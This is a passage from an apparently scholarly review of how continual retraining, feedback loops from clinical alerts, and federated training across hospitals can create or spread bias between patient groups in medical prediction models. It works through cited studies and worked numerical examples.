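**Replay** keeps a small sample of old cases and mixes them into each new round of training. It preserves the link between real patients and their real outcomes. Its success depends on the size and quality of the sample. *LibContinual* (2025), which describes a software library for continual learning, notes that storing old cases uses memory and may put privacy at risk. A random sample also contains each patient group in roughly the same proportion as the past data, so if a group makes up 2% of past patients, a sample of 3,000 cases will include about 60 from that group.

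**Distillation** needs no old cases. The developers keep a copy of the old model, run it on the new patients, and penalise the new model for departing from the old one's predictions:

training loss = error on the new cases + λ × (difference between old and new predictions)

where λ sets how strongly the old predictions count. This preserves the old model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and it does so only for the kinds of patients who appear in the new data. If a group has disappeared from the batch, distillation has no patients on whom to compare the two models.

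**Pseudo-labels** are also made from the old model's predictions, but developers convert these into yes-or-no answers and train the new model on them as if they were diagnoses. This is useful when new X-rays are labeled only for newly added diseases. But if the old model often missed pneumonia in women, those misses become "no pneumonia" labels for the new one.

**Elastic weight consolidation** protects the parameters themselves. Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2025), in *BM-CL*, give the penalty as

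½ · Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

where θⱼ* is the old value of a parameter, θⱼ is its new value, and Fⱼ estimates how much the old predictions depended on it. Developers usually estimate Fⱼ from all the old cases together, so a parameter that matters only to a small group can look unimportant. Mansilla and colleagues instead estimate it from the groups that the model serves best. Their aim is to correct bias against other groups without making the model worse for these, a loss that they regard as a kind of forgetting.

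### Chest X-rays, skin images and faked faces

*Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging* (Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how such methods affect fairness. The researchers trained a network on chest X-rays in five stages, each of which added two or three diseases, and compared it with a network trained on all the stages together. The table shows the results for the CheXpert dataset. The sex gap is men's sensitivity minus women's, and the age gap is the sensitivity for patients under 20 minus that for patients over 60.

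| Method | AUC | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages together | 0.78 | 0.008 | 0.148 |
| Distillation | 0.68 | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.061 |
| Distillation with replay | 0.67 | −0.002 | 0.023 |
| Replay | 0.60 | −0.013 | 0.065 |
| No protection against forgetting | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Compared with training the network on all the stages together, distillation more than tripled the sex gap but cut the age gap by more than half. Ceccon and colleagues recommend pseudo-labels, which gave the highest AUC of the staged methods and almost no sex gap. Replay did badly because each stored X-ray was labeled only for the diseases of its own stage, so the old and new labels contradicted each other.

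The last row shows that a small gap does not necessarily mean a model is fair. The network without protection was barely better than chance, and almost equally bad for everyone. All the staged methods had a much lower AUC than joint training, so their smaller age gaps may partly reflect worse detection in young patients. The age result also did not hold in the study's second dataset, from the NIH, where the age gap was −0.024 with joint training (slightly favouring older patients) and 0.046 with distillation (favouring younger ones).

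Ceccon and colleagues report a single value for each method, with no standard deviation or confidence interval, so a difference of 0.020 between two sex gaps could come from chance variation between training runs. They also added diseases at successive training stages, whereas a hospital model that keeps learning usually predicts the same outcome in a changing population. The study supports measuring gaps after each update, but it is weak evidence about which method is fairest.

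In *BiasPruner*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2025) tested how bias in some of the training data affects a network. They trained the network on two small sets of skin images in turn, and skewed one set by removing images until skin tone correlated with diagnosis. When the first set was skewed, training on a balanced second set did not remove the bias. The network's accuracy on the second set's diagnoses differed by 25 percentage points between light and dark skin, compared with 13 points when both sets were balanced.

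Strong elastic weight consolidation carried more of the old bias into the new task than weak consolidation did, so a hospital that protects old knowledge more strongly should expect to keep more of the old bias too. Weak consolidation, however, lost more of what the network had learned before. When the second set was the skewed one, accuracy on the first set fell by 20.6 points under weak consolidation and 12.7 points under strong consolidation. Removing images also left the network less to learn from, which may explain part of these losses.

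The best evidence on repeated updates comes from outside medicine. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of computer-generated faces on 11 datasets in order of publication, repeating each experiment five times. After the last dataset, they tested the detectors again on the first. One measure, the average distance between each group's sensitivity and overall sensitivity, changed as follows across ten skin tones.

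| Training | Average distance (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| After the first dataset only | 0.002 ± 0.001 |
| All 11, keeping all past data | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| All 11, replay (GradMatch) | 0.064 ± 0.024 |
| All 11, replay (DER++) | 0.096 ± 0.012 |
| All 11, elastic weight consolidation | 0.173 ± 0.012 |
| All 11, no protection | 0.206 ± 0.014 |

These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Keeping all the data preserved fairness almost completely. The two replay methods kept average accuracy at about 88% but preserved only part of the fairness, and on some measures the replay methods did worse than no protection. For example, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 0.22 with either replay method and 0.10 without protection.

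The repeated runs also help in judging the X-ray study. For men and women, the distance with GradMatch averaged 0.030, with a standard deviation of 0.029. That standard deviation is larger than the 0.020 difference that Ceccon and colleagues found between distillation and joint training. The tasks differ, but this variation shows that a single run can establish little about a gap of that size.

Das and colleagues found that the replay store closely followed each group's share of the data, so the network replayed fewer examples from small groups. *Replay on Demand*, a study of language models, found a similar weakness. The kinds of text that a model forgot most without replay were generally still the ones it forgot most with a fixed amount of replay. But group size does not fully explain the bias. Elastic weight consolidation protected dark-skinned women, who made up about 12% of the face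 data, better than women with medium skin tones, who made up about 34%. Giving small groups extra places in the store would therefore help with replay, but might not be enough.

Das and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier work, including the X-ray study, which they read as showing that continual learning can improve fairness. The X-ray results are more mixed, because distillation widened the sex gap. The face datasets also differ from one another far more than a hospital's patients usually do from year to year, so the clinical effects may be smaller. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis, shows that a model can forget even when developers keep and replay all the earlier data.

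### Four ways to retrain a diabetes model

The glucose study by Bilionis and colleagues is closer to clinical practice, because its model kept predicting the same outcome as new patients arrived. The researchers tried four strategies: never updating the model, retraining it on all past periods, retraining it on the latest period only, and retraining it on a random sample of all past periods about as large as one period's data. The table gives the average gap in sensitivity, in percentage points.

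| Training data | Sex | Age | Caregivers' education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period only (never updated) | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest period only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past periods | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past periods | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The paper's table does not support its claim that training only on the latest period "consistently amplified subgroup disparities". Of the four strategies, this one had the smallest sensitivity gap between girls and boys, and the smallest difference in how often the model flagged them. Compared with never updating the model, it widened the sensitivity gap only for age, by one point.

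The figures do support a narrower claim, that for age, education and income, training on only the latest period left larger gaps than either strategy that drew on the whole past. One of those strategies used a random sample about as large as one period's data. Its smaller gaps suggest that the latest period's narrow range of patients caused the larger gaps, not simply its small number of cases.

Even this is tentative. Each dataset had 99 to 181 participants, so a model trained on one of the six periods learned from about 17 to 30 young people. A few unusual participants could shift a gap by several points, and Bilionis and colleagues give no standard deviations for these averages.

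### Predictions that flip

Two versions of a model can be equally accurate and still disagree about a particular patient. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical images and network design. The networks in a set differed only in the random starting values of the last layer, and their accuracy did not differ significantly, except between two networks in one set. Yet the networks in one set failed to agree on 1.2% of blood-cell images, and those in another failed to agree on half of the breast ultrasounds.

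The disagreement was concentrated in difficult cases, which suggests why some groups would see more of it. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each makes a mistake, provided their combined predictions are well calibrated. If this also holds within each group, and a model is wrong for 5% of patients in one group and 15% in another, retraining will change its predictions about three times as often for the second group. A group for which the model is already less accurate would then also get less stable predictions.

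Bilionis and colleagues measured such changes directly. From one retraining to the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. They called a participant's predictions unstable if more than 20% of them flipped, which in their set-up meant at least one flip during the experiment. Instability differed by sex and caregiver education, as well as by age and income, as described earlier. Predictions were unstable for 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, and for 5.1% of children whose caregivers had less education and 4.4% of the others.

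Apart from the one by age, these differences are small. If each group had about half of the 496 participants, one percentage point would be two or three children. The pattern is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it for sex or education.

Other research suggests that disagreement between models is uneven, but does not settle how common it is. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two types of model for predicting deaths in intensive care across 158 groups of patients. There were enough data to support a clear finding of disagreement only for patients with heart conditions. One model was also less accurate overall, so this was not purely a case of equally good models disagreeing. In criminal justice, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo,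 2026) found that similarly accurate models can agree about individuals far more often than the theoretical worst case implies.

One remedy is to train several models and withhold a prediction when they disagree, so that a doctor decides without it. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable. But withholding predictions can affect groups unequally. Bilionis and colleagues tried a related method, which withholds a prediction when a patient is too unlike those in the training data. It withheld more than a tenth of weekly predictions for 8.4% of children from lower-income households and 5.3% of those from higher-income ones.

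## Learning from outcomes that the model itself has changed

The retraining experiments described so far used stored records, so the models' predictions never affected anyone's care. In a working hospital, an alert can lead doctors to treat a patient, order a test or write a different diagnosis in the record. If the developers retrain the model on those patients' records, it learns partly from outcomes that its own alerts changed. Researchers call this a feedback loop, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warned of it particularly for systems that learn continuously. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) distinguishes loops in which a decision determines which cases enter the training data from loops in which the decision changes the outcomes.

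### When treatment works

A successful alert can look like a false alarm in the patient's record. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that flags a patient as likely to return to hospital. Follow-up care prevents the readmission, so the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that such models could become victims of their own success.

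*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect of retraining on outcomes that a model has changed. For example, if a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission and a risk score leads doctors to take patients off the drug, fewer of these patients will end up in hospital. A new model trained on their original prescriptions and later outcomes will underestimate the danger of the drug.

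The same mechanism can affect two groups differently. Suppose that patients in groups A and B all have a 20% risk of a complication without treatment, and that treatment halves the risk. The clinic flags anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, so the original model flags everyone. Doctors treat 80% of group A but only 30% of group B, perhaps because group B lives further from the clinic. The observed rate in each group is

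20% × (1 − 0.5 × share treated)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Share treated | 80% | 30% |
| Observed rate, which the retrained model learns | 12% | 17% |
| Flagged after retraining | No | Yes |

The retrained model matches the observed rates, but the clinic needs to know the risk without treatment to decide whom to treat. The model stops flagging group A because treatment lowered the group's complication rate to 12%. If doctors then stop treating these patients, the rate rises to 20%. The next version learns from these untreated patients, predicts 20% and flags group A again.

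Liley and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can produce this kind of permanent swing between two values when the outcome responds strongly to the score. When the response is weaker, the predictions can settle at a value that correctly accounts for the model's own effect. Suppose doctors always treat a share of group A equal to four times the predicted risk. The predictions then run 20%, 12%, 15.2%, 13.9% and so on, until they settle at 14.3%. The model is now accurate, but doctors treat 57% of the group instead of the original 80%, and 14.3% of patients have the complication instead of 12%. The proof assumes that each version trains only on the latest period's patients.

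### When alerts affect who is tested

Now suppose the true risk is 20% in both groups, but doctors test group B less and record only 60% of its cases. The model learns a risk of 20% for group A and 12% for group B. With the same 15% threshold, it stops flagging group B. Without alerts, doctors order even fewer tests for these patients. If the share of cases they record falls to 45%, the next version learns a risk of 9%.

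*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes this pattern, in which unequal diagnosis rates lead to growing errors and delays in treatment. In the treatment loop, when doctors stop treating group A, the group's complications appear in the record and raise its predicted risk again. The diagnosis loop has no such built-in correction, because an undiagnosed case is not recorded unless the patient later returns with more serious illness.

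In both examples, the model needs inputs that let it tell the groups apart, but these don't have to include race or sex. A postcode, the type of insurance or the number of past visits might be enough. If the groups are equal in size and the model cannot distinguish them, it learns the average for both. In the treatment example the average is 14.5%, just below the threshold, so both groups lose their alerts. In the testing example it is 16%, so both keep them.

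### Predictions that come true

A loop can also reinforce itself when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would have helped most.

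A hypothetical example with 100 patients for each kind of tumour shows why the model still looks good. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. While everyone receives radiotherapy, a model that predicts longer survival for slow-growing tumours has an AUC of 0.60. After the centre adopts the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two kinds of tumour.

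Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC cannot fall when treatment never reduces survival and doctors give it only to patients with the better prognosis. They also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed any outcomes. In the earlier two-group example, the original prediction of 20% became inaccurate because treatment helped, which is one reason such models are difficult to monitor. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one.

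Such a loop can start from an accurate model. If a group has received worse care in the past, the model will correctly predict worse outcomes for that group. Doctors who reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis will then withhold it from the group.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its prognostic model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. These patients do not receive ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO then improves, the hospital will have no data to show that it could now save some of these patients.

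*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* finds the same problem in tests that use recordings of the brain's electrical activity to predict neurological recovery. If a test wrongly predicts a poor outcome and the prediction leads to one, the prediction enters the data as correct, and developers may then use those data to refine the test.

### Labels that repeat the model's errors

A model can change a patient's record without changing the patient's health. For example, a radiologist may accept a model's mistaken suggestion of pneumonia and write it in a report that is later used to label training data. This problem, called label contamination, can affect models that diagnose existing disease as well as those that predict future events.

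Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. If clinicians accept every suggestion, the new data will contain 180 false cases, more than the 100 real ones. A second group of the same size and disease rate, but with a false-alarm rate of 10%, would have 90 false cases. The retrained model would therefore learn a higher risk for the first group, whose patients already had more false alarms.

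Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated wrong predictions that change the recorded outcome, using data from 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Their motivating example is a self-fulfilling prediction, where a patient wrongly expected to die receives palliative care and then dies. But the simulation only changes a wrongly flagged patient's label to match the prediction, so it also represents cases where a clinician copies the model's wrong diagnosis into the record.

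The models started with a false-alarm rate of 20%. When clinicians followed every suggestion, the rate in a simple regression model rose with each update, while its AUC stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but the developers' procedure for choosing the threshold relied partly on the false labels. The rate rose more slowly when clinicians followed only some of the suggestions.

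Adjusting the model on only the newest batch of data raised the false-alarm rate fastest, and refitting it on only the past year's data was also among the worst methods. Including the original training data slowed the increase because those labels came from before deployment. A system that learns continually and discards old records would lose this protection.

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks with more layers deteriorated more when the initial false-alarm rate was high. They also point out that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing clinicians its predictions, cannot reveal the problem, because predictions that no one sees cannot change any labels.

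Outside medicine, *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models that learn from data containing earlier models' outputs, and found that retraining can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. The amplification has a limit if the model stays consistently calibrated. The calibration of Adam and colleagues' regression model worsened after updates, so it did not meet this condition.

### How large the effects are

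Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) report the largest estimates in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one simulation, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, retrained a model that predicts death after each period, and set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. They assumed that some correct alerts had prevented a death and changed those patients' labels to survival.

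Even when only 5% of correct alerts prevented a death, the model's specificity after one retraining was 0.27, compared with 0.44 if the alerts had no effect. Its AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82. This relative drop in specificity is the largest in the 9% to 39% range that ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports for one retraining, based on the published version of the study.

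Successful treatment may explain only part of this loss. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classed as low-risk died from neglect. At a death rate of 10%, that would be about four deaths per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the alerts prevented. Deaths among apparently low-risk patients reduce specificity especially sharply, because the developers must lower the threshold to keep catching 90% of deaths.

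Using one model can also damage another that has never been used. In another simulation, doctors used a model to prevent kidney injury, which also prevented some deaths. A new model for predicting death, trained on the resulting records, had a specificity of 0.58 instead of 0.63 when 5% of correct kidney alerts prevented the injury, and 0.54 when half did. A hospital can therefore create a feedback loop between two models even if it never retrains either on its own results.

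*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulations on CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had already expected the patient to deteriorate in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in 30, and disagreed in 34. The simulation closest to what the researchers observed assumed that 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome.

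They estimated that each retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses would add up over time. Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss of AUC with a lower rate of prevention. The Toronto estimate deserves more weight for hospitals like St. Michael's because it draws on clinicians' actual responses, but it comes from one hospital and the retraining was simulated.

None of these clinical simulations reports results by patient group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) compares two groups in a simulated recommendation system where each decision made the outcome 20% more or less likely. The model started unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. This supports the idea that a feedback loop can create a gap between groups, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that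 gap in medicine.

### Accounting for treatment

The most direct remedy is to include treatment in the model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend predicting each patient's outcome under a specified treatment option, such as giving no preventive drug. In the first worked example, such a model would ideally predict an untreated risk of 20% for both groups, regardless of how many patients doctors had treated.

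Training only on untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because doctors tend to treat those who seem sickest. Suppose that the 80% of group A who received treatment would have had a 22% risk without it, and the other 20% had a 12% risk. The group's average risk without treatment is still 20%, but a model trained only on the untreated patients learns 12%, the same wrong figure as before. Developers can correct for this if they have recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A randomised trial avoids the problem but is expensive, and care may have changed by the time it finishes.

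Many hospitals lack the records needed to account for a model's effect on outcomes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) argues that most British health services cannot record every intervention, let alone how much a score influenced it. That influence is hard to record because a doctor who sees a high score might have prescribed the same drug without it.

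A simpler approach is to leave flagged patients out of the next round of training. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, this approach came closest to the result of removing only the false labels, but it also discards many of the real cases. Vaid and colleagues found that removing patients whose predictions doctors had acted on did not fully restore performance. They also gave the model an extra input that marked these patients, but the model relied on that input too heavily.

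Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who did not have the outcome from the new data, and found that this may reduce the damage. But if developers drop all such patients, every flagged patient who remains has the outcome, so the retrained model may greatly overestimate risk for similar patients. Its AUC could still be high, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients.

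### Held-out patients

A hospital can instead keep a held-out set of patients for whom it calculates no score. Doctors can still offer these patients every treatment. Liley and colleagues suggest retraining the model on these patients' data alone. If the hospital selects them at random, their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care without the score.

The ethical objection to holding patients out is that the hospital withholds useful information from some patients for the benefit of others. Researchers running clinical trials usually answer this objection by pointing to uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues accept that this defence fails here, because held-out patients lose the benefit of a score known to help, and the hospital has no reason to use one that doesn't.

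Their main reply is that the alternatives also harm patients. A model that nobody updates becomes less accurate as care changes, and one retrained on outcomes it has changed may underestimate the risk of patients who need treatment. A small held-out set could keep the score accurate for everyone else. Held-out patients still have their doctor's judgement and access to the same treatments, so they may lose little when the score is only one of many considerations.

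Whether this reply succeeds depends on the condition. Chislett and colleagues compare SPARRA, a Scottish score that general practitioners can use to see a patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year, with the Epic sepsis model, which updates its predictions every 15 minutes. Withholding a SPARRA score is unlikely to cause immediate harm, so they think a held-out set could be justified. Withholding a sepsis alert could lead to a patient's death, and they call a held-out set for sepsis a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. A held-out set is therefore least acceptable where an alert can do the most good, which is also where an inaccurate score is most dangerous.

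Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but some groups volunteer less than others, and the retrained model could become less accurate for them. Choosing whole clinics at random would give everyone in a clinic the same care, but care would differ between clinics, and the chosen clinics might not represent the population. Selecting individuals at random without their consent would give the least biased data, but Chislett and colleagues warn that it could damage trust in the health service.

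A held-out set may contain too few patients from a small group to reveal a moderate error in their predicted risk. The same difficulty arises when developers try to correct a model separately for each group. Holding out a larger share of a small group would give a better estimate, but more of its patients would go without the score.

Even a large held-out set removes only the effects of the score. Suppose that without the score, doctors would treat 40% of group A and 10% of group B. In the first worked example, the held-out patients would have observed rates of 16% and 19%, although both groups have the same untreated risk. If doctors record only 60% of group B's cases in ordinary care, a model trained on held-out patients will also estimate group B's risk as 12%. To correct this under-recording, the hospital would have to test a random sample of patients from both groups, including those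 whom doctors would not normally test.

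## How bias spreads between hospitals in a federation

Every route to bias described so far can occur within a single hospital. Federated training adds another, because each hospital receives a model that the others helped train. A hospital can end up with a biased model even if its own records would have produced a fair one. When the server averages the hospitals' versions, the resulting model can also perform worse for a group that one hospital's version served well.

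### How averaging divides influence

Suppose that the hospitals with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 cases in the earlier example have 80, 30 and 300 cases from a minority group, respectively. The smallest hospital then treats 73% of the group's patients, but under FedAvg it has 5% of the influence on the model.

Suppose a parameter must rise from 0 to 1 for the model to fit this group. Local training at the smallest hospital raises it to 1, the other two hospitals leave it at 0, and the average is 0.05. If training at the larger hospitals doesn't change the parameter in later rounds either, the average rises to about 0.10 after two rounds and 0.40 after ten. But if their training returns it to 0 each round, because 0 suits most of their patients, the average stays at 0.05 however long training continues.

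FedAvg gives each case one ten-thousandth of the total weight, as it would have if the hospitals pooled their records, so the weighting itself doesn't disadvantage the group more than ordinary training would. If every hospital made a single adjustment per round, calculated from all its cases, FedAvg would produce the same model as pooled training. But hospitals make many adjustments before each averaging step to reduce communication. Their versions of the model diverge, and averaging three versions fitted to different patients does not produce the model that best fits all the patients together.

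A federated model can perform worse for a small group because any training that minimises average error favours the majority, or because averaging the hospitals' models adds further error. Only a comparison with a model trained on pooled data can separate these causes.

### Hospitals that miss rounds

The smallest hospital's average weight is 5% only if it joins every round. If it joins half of them, its average weight falls to 2.5%. In the rounds it misses, the parameter may go back to 0, erasing the group's small gain. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that data and computing power are especially scarce among participants that serve minority populations, so the hospitals that could contribute the most about a group may also miss the most rounds.

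*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) studies this problem in personal devices. In the phone records used, 213 of 1,000 phones were available for training less than 5% of the time. Behfar and Mortier warn that if members of one group drop out more often, the model may drift towards the groups that remain. Their server compensates by favouring rarely available devices when they are online. It can also reuse a missing device's last update, giving it less weight as it ages.

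A federation of three hospitals would need a different correction, because its server already uses every available hospital and cannot select one more often. The server could instead double the small hospital's weight to 10% in the rounds that hospital joins. Behfar and Mortier tested their method on everyday photographs, so their results do not show how much irregular participation would widen a gap between patient groups.

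In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, on eye scans from 16,681 patients of one Massachusetts hospital, whom they divided into three simulated sites. The AUC for Hispanic patients was 0.862 when all three sites joined every training round and 0.842 when the server picked two at random. With standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.020, this difference could be due to chance. Because the selection was random, all the sites missed about the same number of rounds, so the experiment did not test the dangerous case, in which one hospital misses far more than the others.

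### The census experiment

Chang and Shokri (2023) describe *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* as the first comprehensive analysis of how federated training affects fairness for each participant. They used American census records from 51 parties (the 50 states and Puerto Rico), each with 1,000 training and 2,000 test records. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health insurance or was employed. In another task, networks predicted from celebrity photographs whether a person was young.

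For each task, the researchers compared separate training by each party, centralised training on all the records, and FedAvg with every party taking part in every round. They measured the fairness gap among each party's own people, called the local gap, and averaged it over the parties. Their main measure was the larger of the differences between groups in sensitivity and in false-alarm rate.

| Task and groups compared | Separate | Centralised | Federated |
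|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age in photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Compared with separate training, federated training gave the parties more accurate models on every task, but the models were fairer on some tasks and less fair on others. On the income task, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 78.5%, but the sex gap grew by about a third. On health coverage and employment, all four gaps narrowed, in one case from 0.374 to 0.237.

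According to the paper's abstract, federated training produces more bias than centralised training. The table supports this for income and the photographs, but the two methods showed about the same bias for health coverage and employment. Even for income by sex, the centralised and federated gaps differed by only 0.021, less than the centralised gap's standard deviation of 0.030 between runs. The difference between federated and separate training is much more certain, because both of those gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.007. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a party can end up with a less fair model than if it had trained alone, but weaker evidence that averaging is the cause.

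It is unclear why the tasks differed. On the income task, the mix of men and women with high and low incomes varied more from party to party than the equivalent mixes did on the other two census tasks, which might explain the wider gap. But the gap also widened on the photograph task, where the researchers divided the photographs among the parties at random.

Less biased parties tended to receive a more biased model than the one they had trained alone, while the most biased parties tended to receive a fairer one. Part of this pattern would appear even if no bias spread, because every party gets the same model and a party that starts with a large gap has more room to improve.

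Chang and Shokri found better evidence of spreading in a further test. In each round, they left one party's update out of the average and measured how the other parties' gaps changed. Updates from the more biased parties widened the others' gaps, and updates from the less biased parties narrowed them. At the least biased party, local training reduced the gap in the shared model, but averaging cancelled the reduction.

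The researchers traced the bias on the income task to the 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters, about 6%, that applied directly to the sex input. Local training at biased parties enlarged these parameters, and averaging spread the increase to every party's model. Shrinking them to a tenth of their size in the finished model reduced the sex gap from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.9%. Multiplying them by ten raised the gap to 0.96. Changing the other parameters in the same layer had little effect on the gap.

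This repair worked because the researchers knew which parameters to change. The surgical models in the Veterans Affairs study had no input for race, and a model that reads chest X-rays has no input labelled "sex". A network can still infer such information from other features, but the information may then be spread over many parameters. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work.

Other ways of combining the parties' models did not solve the problem. Four alternatives to FedAvg, including FedProx, gave sex gaps of 0.199 to 0.203 on the income task. A fifth, Scaffold, halved the gap to 0.099, but its 69.5% accuracy was lower than the parties achieved alone.

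### Evidence from patients

The main experiments used census records and celebrity photographs, not patient data. Chang and Shokri also ran a small test on skin images from four medical centres. Federated training widened the accuracy gap between men and women at all four centres, and at one the gap grew from 6 to 13 percentage points. However, overall accuracy also fell at every centre, in the worst case from 71.7% to 53.6%. No hospital would adopt such a model, so the test is a poor guide to federations that work.

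*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025), a more realistic study, found little sign that averaging adds bias. It used surgical records from two Florida hospitals. The training data covered 51,953 operations in Gainesville and 18,502 in Jacksonville, so FedAvg weights the hospitals at about 74% and 26%. African Americans made up 14% of the patients in Gainesville and 35% in Jacksonville.

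The models predicted nine complications. Federated and pooled training gave similar AUCs for nearly all of them, and the differences between patient groups followed similar patterns under both. AUC differed significantly by race only for sepsis in Gainesville and for death at both hospitals. But AUC does not depend on a threshold, so this comparison could have failed to show a gap between groups in missed cases.

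One result suggests that a drop in performance at one hospital can disadvantage a racial group across the federation. In predicting long stays in intensive care, the federated model had a slightly higher AUC than the pooled model in Gainesville (0.90 compared with 0.89) but a lower one in Jacksonville (0.87 compared with 0.89). Jacksonville treated almost half of the African American patients in the training data but just over a fifth of the White patients. Any drop in performance there therefore affects a much larger share of African American patients than of White patients, even if the model performs equally well for both groups within each hospital.

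Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FairFML*, studied 7,425 North Americans whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. They created artificial sites by dividing these real patients by race or age, then trained models to predict which patients would leave hospital with good neurological function. Ordinary federated models were fairer between women and men than local or pooled models only at some sites and on some measures.

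Few other studies can settle the matter. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the field in question. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review, counted 32 of 38 medical studies as addressing fairness, but a study needed only a substantive discussion of fairness to qualify. Half of the 38 dealt with equal performance across hospitals, which does not guarantee equal performance across patient groups.

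### Reweighting and its costs

The simplest remedy is to change how much each case counts during local training. A common scheme gives every case the weight

(share of patients in the group × share with the outcome) / share who are in the group and have the outcome

with "without the outcome" in place of "with the outcome" for the remaining cases. After weighting, the outcome is equally common in every group. When each party in the census experiment applied such weights by sex, the sex gap on income fell from 0.198 to 0.045, and accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.1%.

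The race gap stayed high, at 0.521 instead of 0.514. Chang and Shokri take this as a sign that correcting one kind of bias may worsen another, but the change is far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.03. Their stronger objection is that the parties may disagree about which gap to reduce, because some have a large gap by sex and others by race.

In medicine, this scheme can also damage calibration. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and a disease affects 20% of the men and 5% of the women. After weighting, the disease appears to affect 12.5% of both groups, so a model trained on the weighted data will tend to underestimate the risk for men and overestimate it for women.

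Li, Wu and colleagues instead add a penalty to each site's training:

training loss = prediction error + λ × (difference in average score between women and men with the same outcome)

where λ sets how much fairness counts. Fairness measures improved by up to 65% compared with the pooled model, and the AUC fell by less than 0.02.

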